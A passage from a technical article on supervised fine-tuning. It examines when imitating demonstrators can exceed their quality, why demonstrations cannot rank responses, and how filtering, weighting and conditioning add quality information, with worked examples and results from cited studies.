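Each demonstrator must tend to supply more of the data where they are better than the other. In the example, the left side is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36.

The condition is necessary but not sufficient. Suppose a scores 0.9 in mathematics and 0.6 in law, while b scores 0.3 and 0.4. If a writes 80% of the mathematics demonstrations and half of the law ones, the left side is 0.18, so the condition holds. But the copy averages 0.64 and a averages 0.75, so it would be better to copy a alone.

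Selection also has a limit. On any single prompt, an exact copy is still a weighted average of its demonstrators, so it can't beat the best one. In the mathematics and law example, it can approach 0.9 but not exceed it.

Abreu and colleagues tested selection by dividing their network of facts into 5,000 areas and giving each expert different areas of knowledge. Each expert knew 1% of all the facts in one setting and 10% in another. When an expert wrote about an entity, the chance of including a particular fact was

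p = αs + (1 − α)

where s is the expert's accuracy in that area. At α = 1, experts never write about areas where their accuracy is zero. At α = 0.8, they still include a fifth of the facts in those areas.

A simplified calculation shows how much restraint the experts need. Suppose that each one knows an area either completely or not at all, and that a fraction c of them know a given fact. The share of statements about that fact which are correct is then

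c / [c + (1 − c)(1 − α)]

With c = 1%, all statements are correct at α = 1, about half at α = 0.99, and 5% at α = 0.8. Non-experts outnumber experts by 99 to 1, so even a little careless writing by each of them can outweigh what the experts write.

With enough experts, the trained model was almost perfectly accurate in both settings, and accuracy rose with α. However, Abreu and colleagues appear to have sampled at temperature 0 here too, and to have given non-experts random false beliefs instead of shared ones. If so, majority voting that cancelled out scattered errors would have contributed to the result. The experiment therefore supports the claim that selection can work at temperature 1 less firmly than the proof does.

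Cunningham (2023) argues in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* that ordinary text often meets the condition, since people tend to write about what they know. A language model can then answer questions about water like a hydrologist and about insects like an entomologist. The effect reverses for subjects such as astrology and conspiracy theories, where the people who write most may be the least accurate. When Cunningham asked GPT-4 in 2023 about the characteristics of Virgos, it listed them as if they were facts.

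Hired annotators don't choose their subjects as freely as people who write online. Cunningham suggests that fine-tuning on their answers might therefore make a model worse at using specialist knowledge, even though it improves most benchmark scores.

### Combining facts from different people

A model may also answer questions that none of its demonstrators could. For example, one demonstrator may know who wrote a film and another may know which award that writer won, while no demonstrator knows both. Abreu and colleagues call this *skill generalisation*. The proof about averages doesn't apply here because the test prompts never appear in training.

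To test it, they gave each simulated expert a single area of knowledge and had the experts write only true facts. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model, on six million paragraphs of single facts, plus 80,000 two-step facts, such as the award won by a film's writer. Both steps of each two-step fact came from the same expert's area. They then tested the model on two-step questions whose steps came from different areas.

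The model answered 34% of these questions correctly, compared with 20% for a simple statistical shortcut. It reproduced the single facts almost perfectly, so the difficulty lay in combining them. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of two-step training examples, and varying the wording of the single facts raised it further, to 37%. When the model could name the intermediate entity before answering, accuracy exceeded 60%. As Abreu and colleagues note, naming the intermediate entity turns generalisation back into selection, because some expert has demonstrated each separate step.

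They explain why a model might learn to combine facts by counting table entries. Memorising two-step facts takes one entry for each of them. Combining takes one entry for each single fact, plus a fixed cost for the procedure. A learner that prefers the smaller table will combine if

number of two-step training facts > number of single facts + fixed cost

The training set had 80,000 two-step facts, and the whole network had about 54,500 single facts. Combining single facts is therefore simpler than memorising the two-step ones, unless the fixed overhead of combining exceeds 25,500 entries. Since the model still failed on most of the test questions, either that overhead is very large for this kind of model or training doesn't favour simple solutions as strongly as assumed here.

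### Predicting text can be harder than writing it

Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argues that a model trained on human text can become more capable than the people who wrote it, because predicting text can take more ability than producing it. Anyone can choose a phrase, compute its hash (a code that is easy to compute but extremely hard to reverse) with a standard program, and publish the hash followed by the phrase. To predict the phrase from the hash, a model would have to reverse the hash.

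Less contrived text has the same property. The results section of a scientific paper reports what happened in an experiment, which its authors may not have been able to predict. A writer may also spend hours on a passage that a model has to predict one token at a time, with limited computation for each.

*How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives a historical example. The astronomer Tycho Brahe recorded the positions of Mars for years but never discovered the laws of planetary motion. A model trained to predict each new entry in his journal would have a lower loss if it worked out those laws.

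In this example, the planet's position determines what the text says, and the person only records it. Cunningham shows the difference with two prompts about Venus. The likely continuation of "Where will Venus be on June the 16th?" is the answer a person would give, while the likely continuation of "On June the 16th Venus was observed to be" is a record of what happened. A model that had found a pattern unknown to astronomers should give the astronomers' answer to the first prompt and the better prediction to the second. Fine-tuning data consists mostly of answers that people or other models composed, so it offers fewer opportunities than pretraining text does to learn patterns that people don't know.

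Yudkowsky's argument shows that human ability isn't a ceiling in principle, but training a model on a hard task doesn't guarantee that the model will learn to solve it. A model that can't reverse a hash can still reduce its loss by spreading its probability over plausible phrases, as in the birth-year example. How well it learns the task depends on its architecture, data and available computation. *If Anyone Builds It* makes the same distinction between what is possible in principle and what current training achieves, and cites studies in which language models trained on orbital paths failed to apply Newton's mechanics.

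It also notes that, since early 2025, AI systems have begun to do novel mathematical work. This is strong evidence that models can exceed their teachers, but it doesn't show that imitation alone is enough, because developers usually train such systems on rewards as well. The same applies to its example of AlphaGo, a program that learned both from human games of Go and by playing against itself before it beat the best players.

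A model that is able to outperform its demonstrators may not do so when it answers. Yudkowsky compares a good predictor to an actress who can foresee which mistakes a person will make and then performs them. Her performance contains as many errors as that person would make, even though she is less error-prone herself.

The running example also shows that loss can fall without quality improving. An exact copy that can't tell who wrote a demonstration has a loss of 1.03 and a quality of 0.68. Suppose small clues in the prompts reveal which annotator will answer. A model that learned to use these clues would lower its loss to 0.99. If the clues revealed every answer in advance, a perfect predictor would have a loss of 0. On prompts with the same mixture of clues, both models would still have an average quality of 0.68, because they would give the wrong answer as often as the annotators did.

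Yudkowsky's argument is compatible with the proof that an exact copy matches the average, because he is describing what a network may have to compute, while the proof covers the quality of its answers at temperature 1. A different prompt or further training might bring out abilities that ordinary sampling doesn't show.

### Errors that most demonstrators share

None of these mechanisms corrects an error that most demonstrators make across the whole range of prompts. Voting works only when wrong answers are scattered. If 20 out of 100 experts know a fact, the right answer is the most common as long as fewer than 20 of the others give the same wrong answer. If 21 do, lowering the temperature towards 0 reduces the model's accuracy on that fact from 20% towards 0%. For the same reason, a very low temperature reduces quality when all three annotators pad their answers.

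Abreu and colleagues point out that non-experts often share misconceptions, and present selection as a way around this. Selection can work if the experts also write more. Suppose all 80 non-experts hold the same false belief. At temperature 1, the copy's accuracy rises with the experts' share of the data, and a vote selects the right answer once each expert writes more than four times as often as each non-expert. If the experts hold the false belief too, changing how much each group writes won't help.

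Combining facts doesn't remove the error either, since a false first step usually leads to a false conclusion. Other text, such as records of observations, might give the model enough information to work out the truth. But on prompts where every annotator gave the same wrong answer, it would still minimise its loss by repeating that answer.

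## Why imitation cannot say that one response is better than another

When annotators all make the same mistake, nothing in their demonstrations identifies it as one. When they disagree, the demonstrations don't show which answer is better. A cloned model can learn that annotators gave answer A more often than answer B, but that doesn't make A better. Ranking the two requires an assumption, not contained in the demonstrations, about why the annotators answered as they did.

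The argument has four steps:

1. Each demonstration contains a prompt and the response that someone gave. It contains no score, and no other response to compare it with.
2. The cross-entropy loss depends on the demonstrations only through how often each response occurs.
3. A response may be common because it is good, but also because it is quick to write, habitual or required by the company's instructions.
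4. Different rankings by quality can therefore lead to the same demonstrations, and training then produces the same policy whichever ranking is true.

In the running example, the demonstrations are 50% A (correct and clear), 30% B (correct but padded) and 20% C (confidently wrong). Suppose an answer's share depends on its quality, r(y), and on a multiplier, m(y), for how easy or habitual it is to write:

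p(y) = m(y) exp(r(y)) / Z

Z is the number that makes the shares add up to 100%. Both rows of this table produce the same demonstrations.

| What readers want | Quality of A / B / C | Ease of A / B / C | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers | 1 / 0.6 / 0 | 0.92 / 0.82 / 1 | 50% / 30% / 20% |
| Fuller answers | 0.6 / 1 / 0 | 1.37 / 0.55 / 1 | 50% / 30% / 20% |

In the first row, readers want short answers, and annotators write A most often mainly because it is the best answer. In the second, readers benefit from the extra text in B, but B takes longer to write, so annotators in a hurry write A. The trained policy is the same in both cases, and near temperature 0 it always gives A. This raises its expected quality from 0.68 to 1 in the first row. In the second, its expected quality stays at 0.60, although always giving B would score 1.

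Frequency is still useful evidence when most annotators are competent and their mistakes are scattered, but someone has to check or assume that this is true of the annotators.

A cloned model can also learn to express judgements of quality if people wrote them down. Pretraining text is full of reviews and corrections, and annotators might include a comparison such as "A is clearer than B" in a demonstration. But the loss doesn't link the model's stated opinion of A and B to how often it produces each of them.

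### Inferring rewards from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer the reward function behind a set of demonstrations. If this always worked, the inferred function could rank any two responses. Ng and Russell identified the main obstacle in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000), which is that many reward functions make the same behaviour optimal. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) gives the extreme example of a reward that is always 0, which fits whatever people do because it makes all behaviour equally good. Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward function under which the observed behaviour most clearly beats the alternatives, but this is a rule of thumb for choosing between reward functions that fit the behaviour equally well.

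Amin and Singh (2016) recognised in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that some of the ambiguity is harmless, and that observing the same agent in more environments can reduce the rest. Doubling every reward, for example, or adding the same amount to each, doesn't change which behaviour is best. A driver who always takes the motorway may want to save time or to avoid traffic lights, and closing the motorway would help to show which.

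This remedy works only if the driver chooses well. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that no amount of observation is enough without an assumption about how rational people are. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner g, a rule that turns rewards into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. The observer knows only the behaviour, π, and that

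g(R) = π

Any reward function at all can satisfy this equation, since the planner might ignore R and produce π regardless. The opposite reward function fits too. Let h be a planner that does whatever g would do if every reward changed sign, so that h(R) = g(−R). Then

h(−R) = g(R) = π

An annotator who always pads their responses may like padding and write what they like, or dislike it and write the opposite of what they like. Both explanations fit the annotator's policy perfectly, so even knowing that policy exactly is not enough to tell which is true.

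The second explanation sounds absurd, but a preference for simplicity doesn't rule it out. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces both the planner and the reward function. Reversing the signs of both takes only a little extra code, so simplicity can't separate a person's goals from their exact opposite. They prove this for any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. The simplest explanations are also useless, such as one in which a perfectly rational person's only goal is to do exactly what they did. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that a realistic explanation is more complex than the useless ones, because it has to describe biases in detail, including why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

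People nevertheless infer one another's preferences all the time, and often agree on what they are. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others tend to want and what behaviour is roughly rational. They call these *normative assumptions*, and compare their result to David Hume's argument that facts about what is cannot by themselves establish what ought to be.

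Later work has looked for assumptions strong enough to determine the reward. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a condition that determines it exactly, but the researcher must already know a policy whose expected reward is zero in every situation. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) recommends observing people on tasks with known rewards to learn how their behaviour relates to their goals. Both remedies add information about rewards from outside the demonstrations.

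*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) studies agents whose preferences can change as a reward gets closer, like someone who plans to save money and then spends it. For such agents, inverse reinforcement learning generally can't even determine which policy is optimal.

This ambiguity does not matter if the aim is only to copy what people did. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that a wrongly inferred reward can still be useful for imitation. The ambiguity becomes a problem when the aim is to find out what people really want, or to do better than they did.

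### Training on good answers can make bad ones more likely

Training a model only on good responses can also make bad ones more likely. In *ORPO*, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) used a dataset in which people had chosen the better of two replies in a dialogue, and fine-tuned OPT-350M, a small language model, on the chosen replies alone. The rejected replies became more probable along with the chosen ones, and sometimes overtook them.

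Hong and colleagues explain that cross-entropy has no direct penalty for the rejected reply. Raising the chosen reply's probability must still lower the probability of something else, because the probabilities of all possible responses add up to 1. But most of the decrease can fall on text that resembles neither reply. Before fine-tuning, a pretrained model might continue a dialogue with a web page or a new question from the user, whereas the chosen and rejected replies both answer the same message, usually in a similar style.

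Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, give a formula for how learning one response affects another. A training step changes the model's log-probabilities by approximately

Δ log π = −η A K G

where η is the step size and G is the gap between the model's current probabilities and the training target. K measures how strongly the two examples depend on the same parameters, and A accounts for the fact that probabilities must add up to 1. In an image classifier, learning that a picture shows a 4 also makes the model more likely to label a similar-looking 9 as a 4.

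A small calculation shows the same effect with answers. Suppose the model's raw score for A is the sum of a weight specific to A and a weight A shares with B because both answer the question. All other text has a separate weight. A and B each start with a probability of 1%, and every demonstration is A.

| Training steps (η = 1) | A | B | Other text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 98.0% |
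| 1 | 15.4% | 5.7% | 78.9% |
| 2 | 62.4% | 9.3% | 28.3% |
| 3 | 78.7% | 7.3% | 13.9% |

B becomes nine times as likely before its probability starts to fall. With enough training on this prompt, that probability would approach zero, because B never appears in the data. Hong and colleagues' result therefore describes how a model generalises during ordinary training, not the policy that minimises the loss. It also comes from one small model and one dataset.

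A more recent experiment gives weak support for the idea that imitation makes little use of the difference between chosen and rejected answers. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter-If You Train Them Right* (2026) compares supervised fine-tuning on chosen answers alone with fine-tuning on both chosen and rejected answers, treating all of them as demonstrations. It also tests direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on each pair to raise the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. The table shows how often each model's answers beat those of a strong reference model. The ranges cover two ways of calculating the win rate.

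| Training | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen answers only | 0.3% to 1.7% | 2.6% to 2.9% |
| Chosen and rejected answers, all as demonstrations | 0.2% to 1.2% | 1.9% to 2.2% |
| DPO | 9.4% to 16.8% | 4.7% to 5.1% |

Removing the rejected answers helped only slightly, but with such low win rates, a large difference between the two fine-tuned versions would be hard to see. The paper also suggests that even the chosen answers in this dataset were poor data for supervised fine-tuning, which could explain part of DPO's advantage.

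*Rolling With Resistance* (2026) shows that rejected answers can determine what a model learns from good ones. It concerns motivational interviewing, a counselling method that helps people find their own reasons to change. A good counsellor keeps the client's goal in view and stays attuned to the client. The study compares replies from trained versions of Qwen3-8B with the original model's, so a score of 50% means no change.

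| Training or prompt | Preferred for persistence | Preferred for attunement |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on good replies only | 35% | 52% |
| DPO: good replies against confrontational ones | 40% | 61% |
| DPO: good replies against ones that gave in to the client | 52% | 53% |
| No training, but an added instruction | 45% | 81% |

Fine-tuning on good replies made the model less persistent, although the replies themselves were both attuned and persistent. The paper concludes that such imitation "carries no signal about which failure to avoid". Pairing good replies with confrontational ones made the model more attuned and less persistent, while pairing them with replies that gave in had no clear effect on either quality. A simple instruction improved attunement far more than these comparisons did.

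Penalising bad responses can also have side effects. If training pushes down a response that was already improbable, most of the probability it loses goes to whichever response was most probable before, which might be neither the chosen nor the rejected one. Ren and Sutherland call this the *squeezing effect* and use it to explain why long DPO training can make even the chosen responses less likely. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) notes similar downward pressure when models are trained to forget information and in some forms of reinforcement learning.

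### When probability is a good guide to quality

If a cloned model had learned which responses are better, its probabilities should rank them correctly. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, tested this with models of 13 million to 52 billion parameters. They trained one set of models to imitate the better response in each pair, then ranked new responses by the average log-probability per token that these models assigned. They trained another set on both responses to give the better one a higher score.

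Imitation models and scoring models did about equally well on tasks with right and wrong answers. For one of these tasks, Askell and colleagues collected about 500,000 Python functions, had models write new versions, and ran tests to see which worked. On tasks where answers differ by degree, the scoring models did far better, and their advantage tended to grow with model size. These tasks included choosing the better of two summaries, the more sensible continuation of a story and the more pleasant of two situations.

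Why would this distinction matter? Suppose that writers produce response y with probability q(y), and that w(y) is its chance of beating another response drawn at random. Its share of the chosen responses is then proportional to

q(y) × w(y)

An imitator learns this product, which mixes how common a response is with how good it is. For example, suppose an article has three possible summaries, and writers produce the excellent one 10% of the time, the fair one 60% and the poor one 30%. The excellent summary beats both of the others, so its w is 0.9, while the fair one beats only the poor one, so its w is 0.3. Of the chosen summaries, 67% are fair and 33% are excellent. An imitator that copies the chosen summaries perfectly therefore gives the fair one a higher probability than the excellent one, even though the excellent one never lost a comparison.

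If every pair in a right-or-wrong task contains one right and one wrong answer, the right one always wins. So w is zero for every wrong answer and none are chosen, however common they are. A copy that generalises well should then rank right answers above wrong ones.

Askell and colleagues give a related explanation: an imitator must either learn from only the very best examples, which leaves little data, or also copy many mediocre ones. They also point out that their imitation models had an unusually strong start on two of the right-or-wrong tasks, because the code models had already seen a great deal of Python and predicting the last word of a passage closely resembles pretraining. Earlier experiments on maths problems, with much less data, had found a larger benefit from learning to recognise correct answers. The line between the two kinds of task isn't sharp, because code that passes its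 tests can still be badly written.

With some of the scoring models, the top-scoring program was less likely to be correct when it was chosen from a larger set of candidates.

The lack of a ranking matters most for requests with many acceptable answers of varying quality, such as summaries, advice and explanations. When answers are either right or wrong, a dataset of correct ones may be enough, though someone still has to check which answers are correct.

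### The reward implied by supervised fine-tuning

Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Imitation* that supervised fine-tuning does more than imitate. They prove that its objective is a special case of *inverse Q-learning*, a form of inverse reinforcement learning. On this view, a fine-tuned model also contains a reward for every token.

Let s be the text so far, a the next token, and Q(s, a) the model's raw score for that token. Define the value of the text so far as

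V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s, a)

The model's probabilities then satisfy log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s). Inverse Q-learning interprets the raw score as the token's reward plus the value of the text it leads to:

Q(sₜ, aₜ) = r(sₜ, aₜ) + V(sₜ₊₁)

Combining the two equations gives

log π(aₜ | sₜ) = r(sₜ, aₜ) + V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

Adding this up over a whole response cancels every intermediate value. The final value is zero by definition, so what remains is

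Σₜ log π(aₜ | sₜ) = Σₜ r(sₜ, aₜ) − V(s₀)

where s₀ is the prompt. Inverse Q-learning, without discounting or an extra penalty on the reward, maximises the average of the right-hand side over the demonstrations. SFT maximises the average of the left-hand side, so the two objectives are identical. V(s₀) is the same for every response to a prompt, so ranking responses by total reward is the same as ranking them by log-probability.

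Using log-probability directly as a reward favours short answers, just as sharpening the distribution over whole responses does. Li and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the log-probability from a copy of the model saved halfway through SFT:

r̂(s, a) = log π_SFT(a | s) − log π_half(a | s)

In one example, a calculation of overtime pay was changed to multiply by 2.2 instead of 1.2. The reward for the incorrect digit was low, while the rewards for most other tokens barely changed.

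They fine-tuned four pretrained models on 100,000 demonstrations, then trained them further with this reward on the same prompts. The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred the resulting answers to those of the ordinary SFT model. The second figure in each cell is for a version that used log-probability alone as the reward.

| Model | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard | LIMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.6% / 49.8% | 62.5% / 46.4% | 62.7% / 46.0% |
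| Qwen 2.5 7B | 57.3% / 46.6% | 55.2% / 44.9% | 59.8% / 45.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 61.0% / 44.5% | 60.7% / 40.3% | 59.3% / 42.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 66.7% / 50.6% | 58.9% / 48.1% | 66.8% / 48.8% |

The full method beat SFT in all twelve comparisons without any new demonstrations or human judgements. This is good evidence that ordinary SFT doesn't extract everything useful from its data.

The theory doesn't refute the argument about rankings, because it assumes the link between frequency and quality that is in dispute. It treats demonstrators as *Boltzmann-rational*, meaning that they choose each option with a probability that rises exponentially with its value. Under this assumption, a more common response to a prompt is always a better one. In the running example, the implied rewards are −0.69 for A, −1.20 for B and −1.61 for C, whether readers want short answers or fuller ones. When all three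 annotators usually pad their answers, B gets −0.36 and A gets −1.61, so the reward favours padding.

Maximising the implied reward doesn't have to take a model beyond its demonstrators either. The theory's objective includes a bonus for varied responses, equal to the policy's entropy, H(π). If the reward is log p, where p is the demonstrators' mixture, the objective becomes

Σᵧ π(y) log p(y) + H(π) = −KL(π ‖ p)

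This is highest when π equals p, so the best policy is again an exact copy. Without the bonus, the best policy always gives the most common response, as sampling at temperature 0 does.

The reward that worked in practice compares two stages of training, so it favours whatever became more probable in the second half of SFT. Training on it should strengthen whatever habit the model was learning then, whether that was reasoning more carefully or padding its responses.

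Some of the improvement may also come from better imitation. The demonstrations came largely from earlier GPT models, and the judge was GPT-4o, which may favour answers in that style. A lower temperature alone probably doesn't explain the gains, because the method beat SFT on the LIMA prompts at every temperature tested.

Li and colleagues also give a guarantee. If the extracted reward is wrong by at most ε for any token, and training raises its total by m, then the true reward rises by at least

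m − 2Hε

where H is now the maximum length of a response. With 500 tokens and an error of only 0.01 per token, m must exceed 10 before the guarantee promises any improvement. And the "true" reward here is the one that explains the demonstrators' choices, which may differ from the quality an evaluator would see.

### Assuming that demonstrations are better

A more direct way to rank responses using demonstrations is to assume that each demonstration is better than the model's own answer. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025) train a reward model on such pairs, use it to improve the policy, then generate new answers and repeat.

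In one experiment, a model with 1 billion parameters learned from 10,000 summaries written by a model with 6.9 billion. A GPT-4 model preferred the small model's summaries to the large one's 24% of the time after SFT and 33% of the time after the full procedure. Human comparisons still contributed indirectly, because the large model's developers had used them to train that model.

In another experiment, the demonstrations were ordinary chatbot dialogues. The table shows how often the reward model scored the better of two responses higher on RewardBench, a public test.

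| Type of comparison | Starting SFT model | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 37% | 80% |
| Difficult chat | 50% | 63% |
| Reasoning | 74% | 88% |
| Safety | 62% | 49% |

The assumption that demonstrations are better than the model's own responses evidently helped with chat and reasoning, but on safety the reward model did no better than guessing. The assumption can also be wrong. If annotators pad their answers and the model answers clearly, the reward model learns from these pairs that padding is better. Some of the gains may also come from training the policy on its own responses, which SFT never does.

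The signal also fades as the policy approaches the demonstrators. Zeng, Liu and colleagues show that the update to the reward model is

E_demo[∇r] − E_model[∇r]

where ∇r is the direction in which the reward model's parameters must move to raise a response's score. The first average is over demonstrations and the second over the policy's responses. If the policy is an exact copy, the averages are equal and the update is zero. In the running example, A would be the demonstration and B the model's answer in 15% of pairs, and in another 15% it would be the other way round. The reward model would therefore learn that A is better than B exactly as often as it learned the opposite.

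## Adding quality information to imitation by filtering, weighting and conditioning

Demonstrations don't show which response is better, but a person or a program can judge their quality. Training can use those judgements while keeping the cross-entropy loss. Developers can remove bad demonstrations (filtering), count good ones more heavily (weighting), or label each response with its quality during training and later ask the model for a good one (conditioning). Gammelli and colleagues describe all three as ways of turning reinforcement learning into imitation learning.

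### Filtering

In the running example, the pooled demonstrations are 50% A (correct and clear), 30% B (correct but padded) and 20% C (confidently wrong). If an editor checks every answer and removes each C, the remaining demonstrations are 62.5% A and 37.5% B. A model that copies this mix exactly has an expected quality of 0.625 × 1 + 0.375 × 0.6 = 0.85, which is higher than the 0.78 average of Annotator 1, the best of the three.

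The whole gain comes from the editor's ability to recognise wrong answers. An editor who removes only some of them achieves less. For the copy to do as well as annotator 1, the editor has to remove about 64% of the C answers and none of the good ones.

The copy still only matches an average, which is now the average of the demonstrations that the editor kept. Li, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning*, prove this and bound the error of an inexact copy. Let r̄ be the average quality of the kept responses, and let ε be the KL divergence from those responses to the model's, averaged over the kept prompts. If quality lies between 0 and 1, then

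|Q(π) − r̄| ≤ √(ε/2)

When ε is 0.01, the copy's quality differs from r̄ by at most 0.07, so a copy of the A and B answers would score between 0.78 and 0.92.

The bound covers only the prompts in the kept set. If nobody answered the hardest prompts acceptably, a filter removes those prompts, and r̄ then does not measure how the model will handle them. A strict filter that kept only A would raise the copy's quality to 1 but also discard half of the data. When Li, Dong and colleagues fine-tuned a model on subsets ranging from the top 60% to the top 10% of responses, the results depended heavily on the cutoff.

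Developers can also filter a model's own attempts, train on those that pass, and repeat. *CUA-Master* (2026) describes this for an agent that operates a computer. In each round, the developers add newly verified attempts to the training set and fine-tune the original base model, because continuing from the previous round's model might make it drift. They then switch to reinforcement learning, with rewards from automatic checks of each task, to get past a plateau.

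### What a pass-or-fail check misses

A correctness check treats A and B as equally good. If all three annotators usually pad their answers, so that the demonstrations are 20% A, 70% B and 10% C, removing C raises the copy's quality only from 0.62 to 0.69. It also raises the share of padded answers from 70% to 78%.

In *Learning What vs. Learning How*, Lee, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) show that demonstrations which pass the same check can have very different effects. They trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to look up and update medical records. The model works through a *harness*, software that determines what it sees and how it must write its commands. The training set had 258 successful demonstrations in two harnesses, plus 107 practice demonstrations in a third, a computer terminal. The practice instructions spelled out every step, so the demonstrator only had to carry them out.

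Two models, one with 4 billion parameters and one with 32 billion, each served as the practice demonstrator. They received the same instructions and had to pass the same automatic check. The smaller model took a median of 17 turns and once took 287, while the larger took a median of 4 and never more than 6. The table shows the trained model's success rates on 61 test tasks.

| Training data | Text-command harness | Terminal | Harness absent from training |
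|---|---|---|---|
| Task demonstrations only | 63.5% | 2.0% | 63.9% |
| With the smaller model's practice | 52.5% | 34.4% | 49.0% |
| With the larger model's practice | 70.2% | 21.7% | 63.8% |

The long-winded practice lowered success in the text-command harness by 11 points, while the concise practice raised it by 7. Both sets had passed the check, which covered only the outcome, not the steps. But on the terminal itself the long-winded set did better, perhaps because its longer demonstrations gave the model more practice there. The margins of error are about 10 points either way, so chance could explain the 7-point rise. The 18-point gap between the two demonstrators is stronger evidence.

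A pass-or-fail check can also discard useful demonstrations. Lee and colleagues repeated the experiment using only practice demonstrations that had failed the check. On a set of reasoning puzzles, most of the failed demonstrations used the harness properly but ended with the wrong answer, and they preserved about 80% of the benefit of practice. On the medical tasks, the failures were long, broken sessions, and almost none of the benefit remained.

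### Where the demonstrations came from

Filtering makes it hard to say how good supervised fine-tuning is in general. In the running example, training with the same loss gives a quality of 0.62 using annotator 2's answers, 0.68 using everyone's, 0.85 after the editor removes C, and 1 if only A remains.

Yuhao Li and Shengchao Liu argue in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* that comparing supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning is "ill-defined" without specifying the source of the demonstrations, because the loss doesn't show where its data came from. The claim that fine-tuning is weak has the same problem, since it may be true when the data are hurried annotators' answers but false when they are solutions that a stronger model found through a long search.

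Li and Liu propose asking whether training makes a model more reliable at things it could already do or brings new behaviour within its practical reach. Both imitation and reinforcement learning can have either effect. Demonstrations found by search may teach a model something it would almost never have produced, while reinforcement learning that keeps the model close to its starting point may only make rare successes common.

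This argument is sound, but it means that someone has to solve the problem of quality in the dataset instead of in the loss. Good demonstrators don't guarantee a good imitator either, as the example of the demonstrators who knew every birth year showed. Li and Liu also acknowledge that if the dataset contains no example of the wanted behaviour, the loss doesn't help the model discover it. Filtering can't supply the missing behaviour either, because if nobody had written A, an editor who removed B and C would have nothing left.

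### Weighting

A filter either keeps a demonstration or removes it. Weighting can use finer judgements by multiplying each demonstration's loss by its quality. In the running example the weights are 1 for A, 0.6 for B and 0 for C. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) notes that this is still cross-entropy training, but with a different target:

target(y | x) ∝ p(y | x) r(x, y)

The best policy now gives A 73.5% of the time and B 26.5%, for a quality of 0.89.

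Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, connect filtering and weighting to the goal of maximising expected reward. Let R(y) be the reward for response y to a given prompt. The expected reward of a policy π can be written using the demonstrators' distribution p:

J(π) = Σᵧ π(y) R(y) = Σᵧ p(y) [π(y)/p(y)] R(y)

For any positive number z, z ≥ 1 + log z. Applying this to the ratio π(y)/p(y) gives

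J(π) ≥ Σᵧ p(y) R(y) log π(y) + constant

where the constant doesn't depend on π. If R is 1 for the responses that a filter keeps and 0 for the rest, the sum is, apart from a fixed factor, the objective of supervised fine-tuning on the filtered data. Training on curated data therefore raises a lower bound on the expected reward, even though no reward appears in the loss.

The lower bound is exact when the model still matches the demonstrators, but it becomes looser, and so less useful, as the model moves away from them. The table shows the bound and the quantity it bounds when A and B pass the check (R = 1) and C fails (R = 0).

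| Policy: A / B / C | Expected reward | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled demonstrations: 50% / 30% / 20% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Copy of the filtered set: 62.5% / 37.5% / 0% | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Nearly always A: 99% / 1% / 0% | 1.00 | 0.12 |

The last two policies always pass, so they earn the same reward. But the filtered copy has a much lower supervised loss, because that loss still penalises a policy for rarely giving B.

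To tighten the bound, Qin and Springenberg propose importance-weighted SFT, which multiplies each kept response's loss by q(y)/p(y). Here p is the demonstrators' distribution, and q starts there and moves towards the current model's. Moving q closer to the model's distribution tightens the bound but makes the weights vary more, which can make training unstable, so they limit how extreme the weights can become.

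These weights can amplify a judgement of quality but can't replace one. Suppose training is exact and q in each round is the previous round's model. With the full quality scores, each round multiplies the probability of B relative to A by 0.6, so the share of A rises from 74% after one round to 82% after two and 96% after five. With pass-or-fail scores, the policy stays at 62.5% A and 37.5% B because both get the same score.

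Real training isn't exact, and the method has improved results even on curated data without finer scores. Qin and Springenberg report 66.7% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and 64.1% on the GPQA science questions, both better than ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. Li, Dong and colleagues separately found that importance weighting raised a score for correct and efficient code from 0.563 to 0.602. Some of this gain presumably comes from how a network generalises from limited data, which the calculation above leaves out.

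Weighting schemes still have to control how far the model moves. Dynamic Fine-Tuning weights each token by the probability the model already gives it. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) shows that this also gives a tighter bound than ordinary fine-tuning but lets the model drift from its starting point, which helps explain why the method works on some reasoning tasks and is unstable on others. By contrast, according to *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, weighting that uses only good examples tends to keep the model near the source of its data, so progress soon requires new samples.

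### Conditioning

Conditioning keeps the bad demonstrations and labels them. During training, the model's input includes each response's score or a label such as "good". In use, the developer supplies the label for the quality they want. By Bayes' rule, the best policy for the label "good" is

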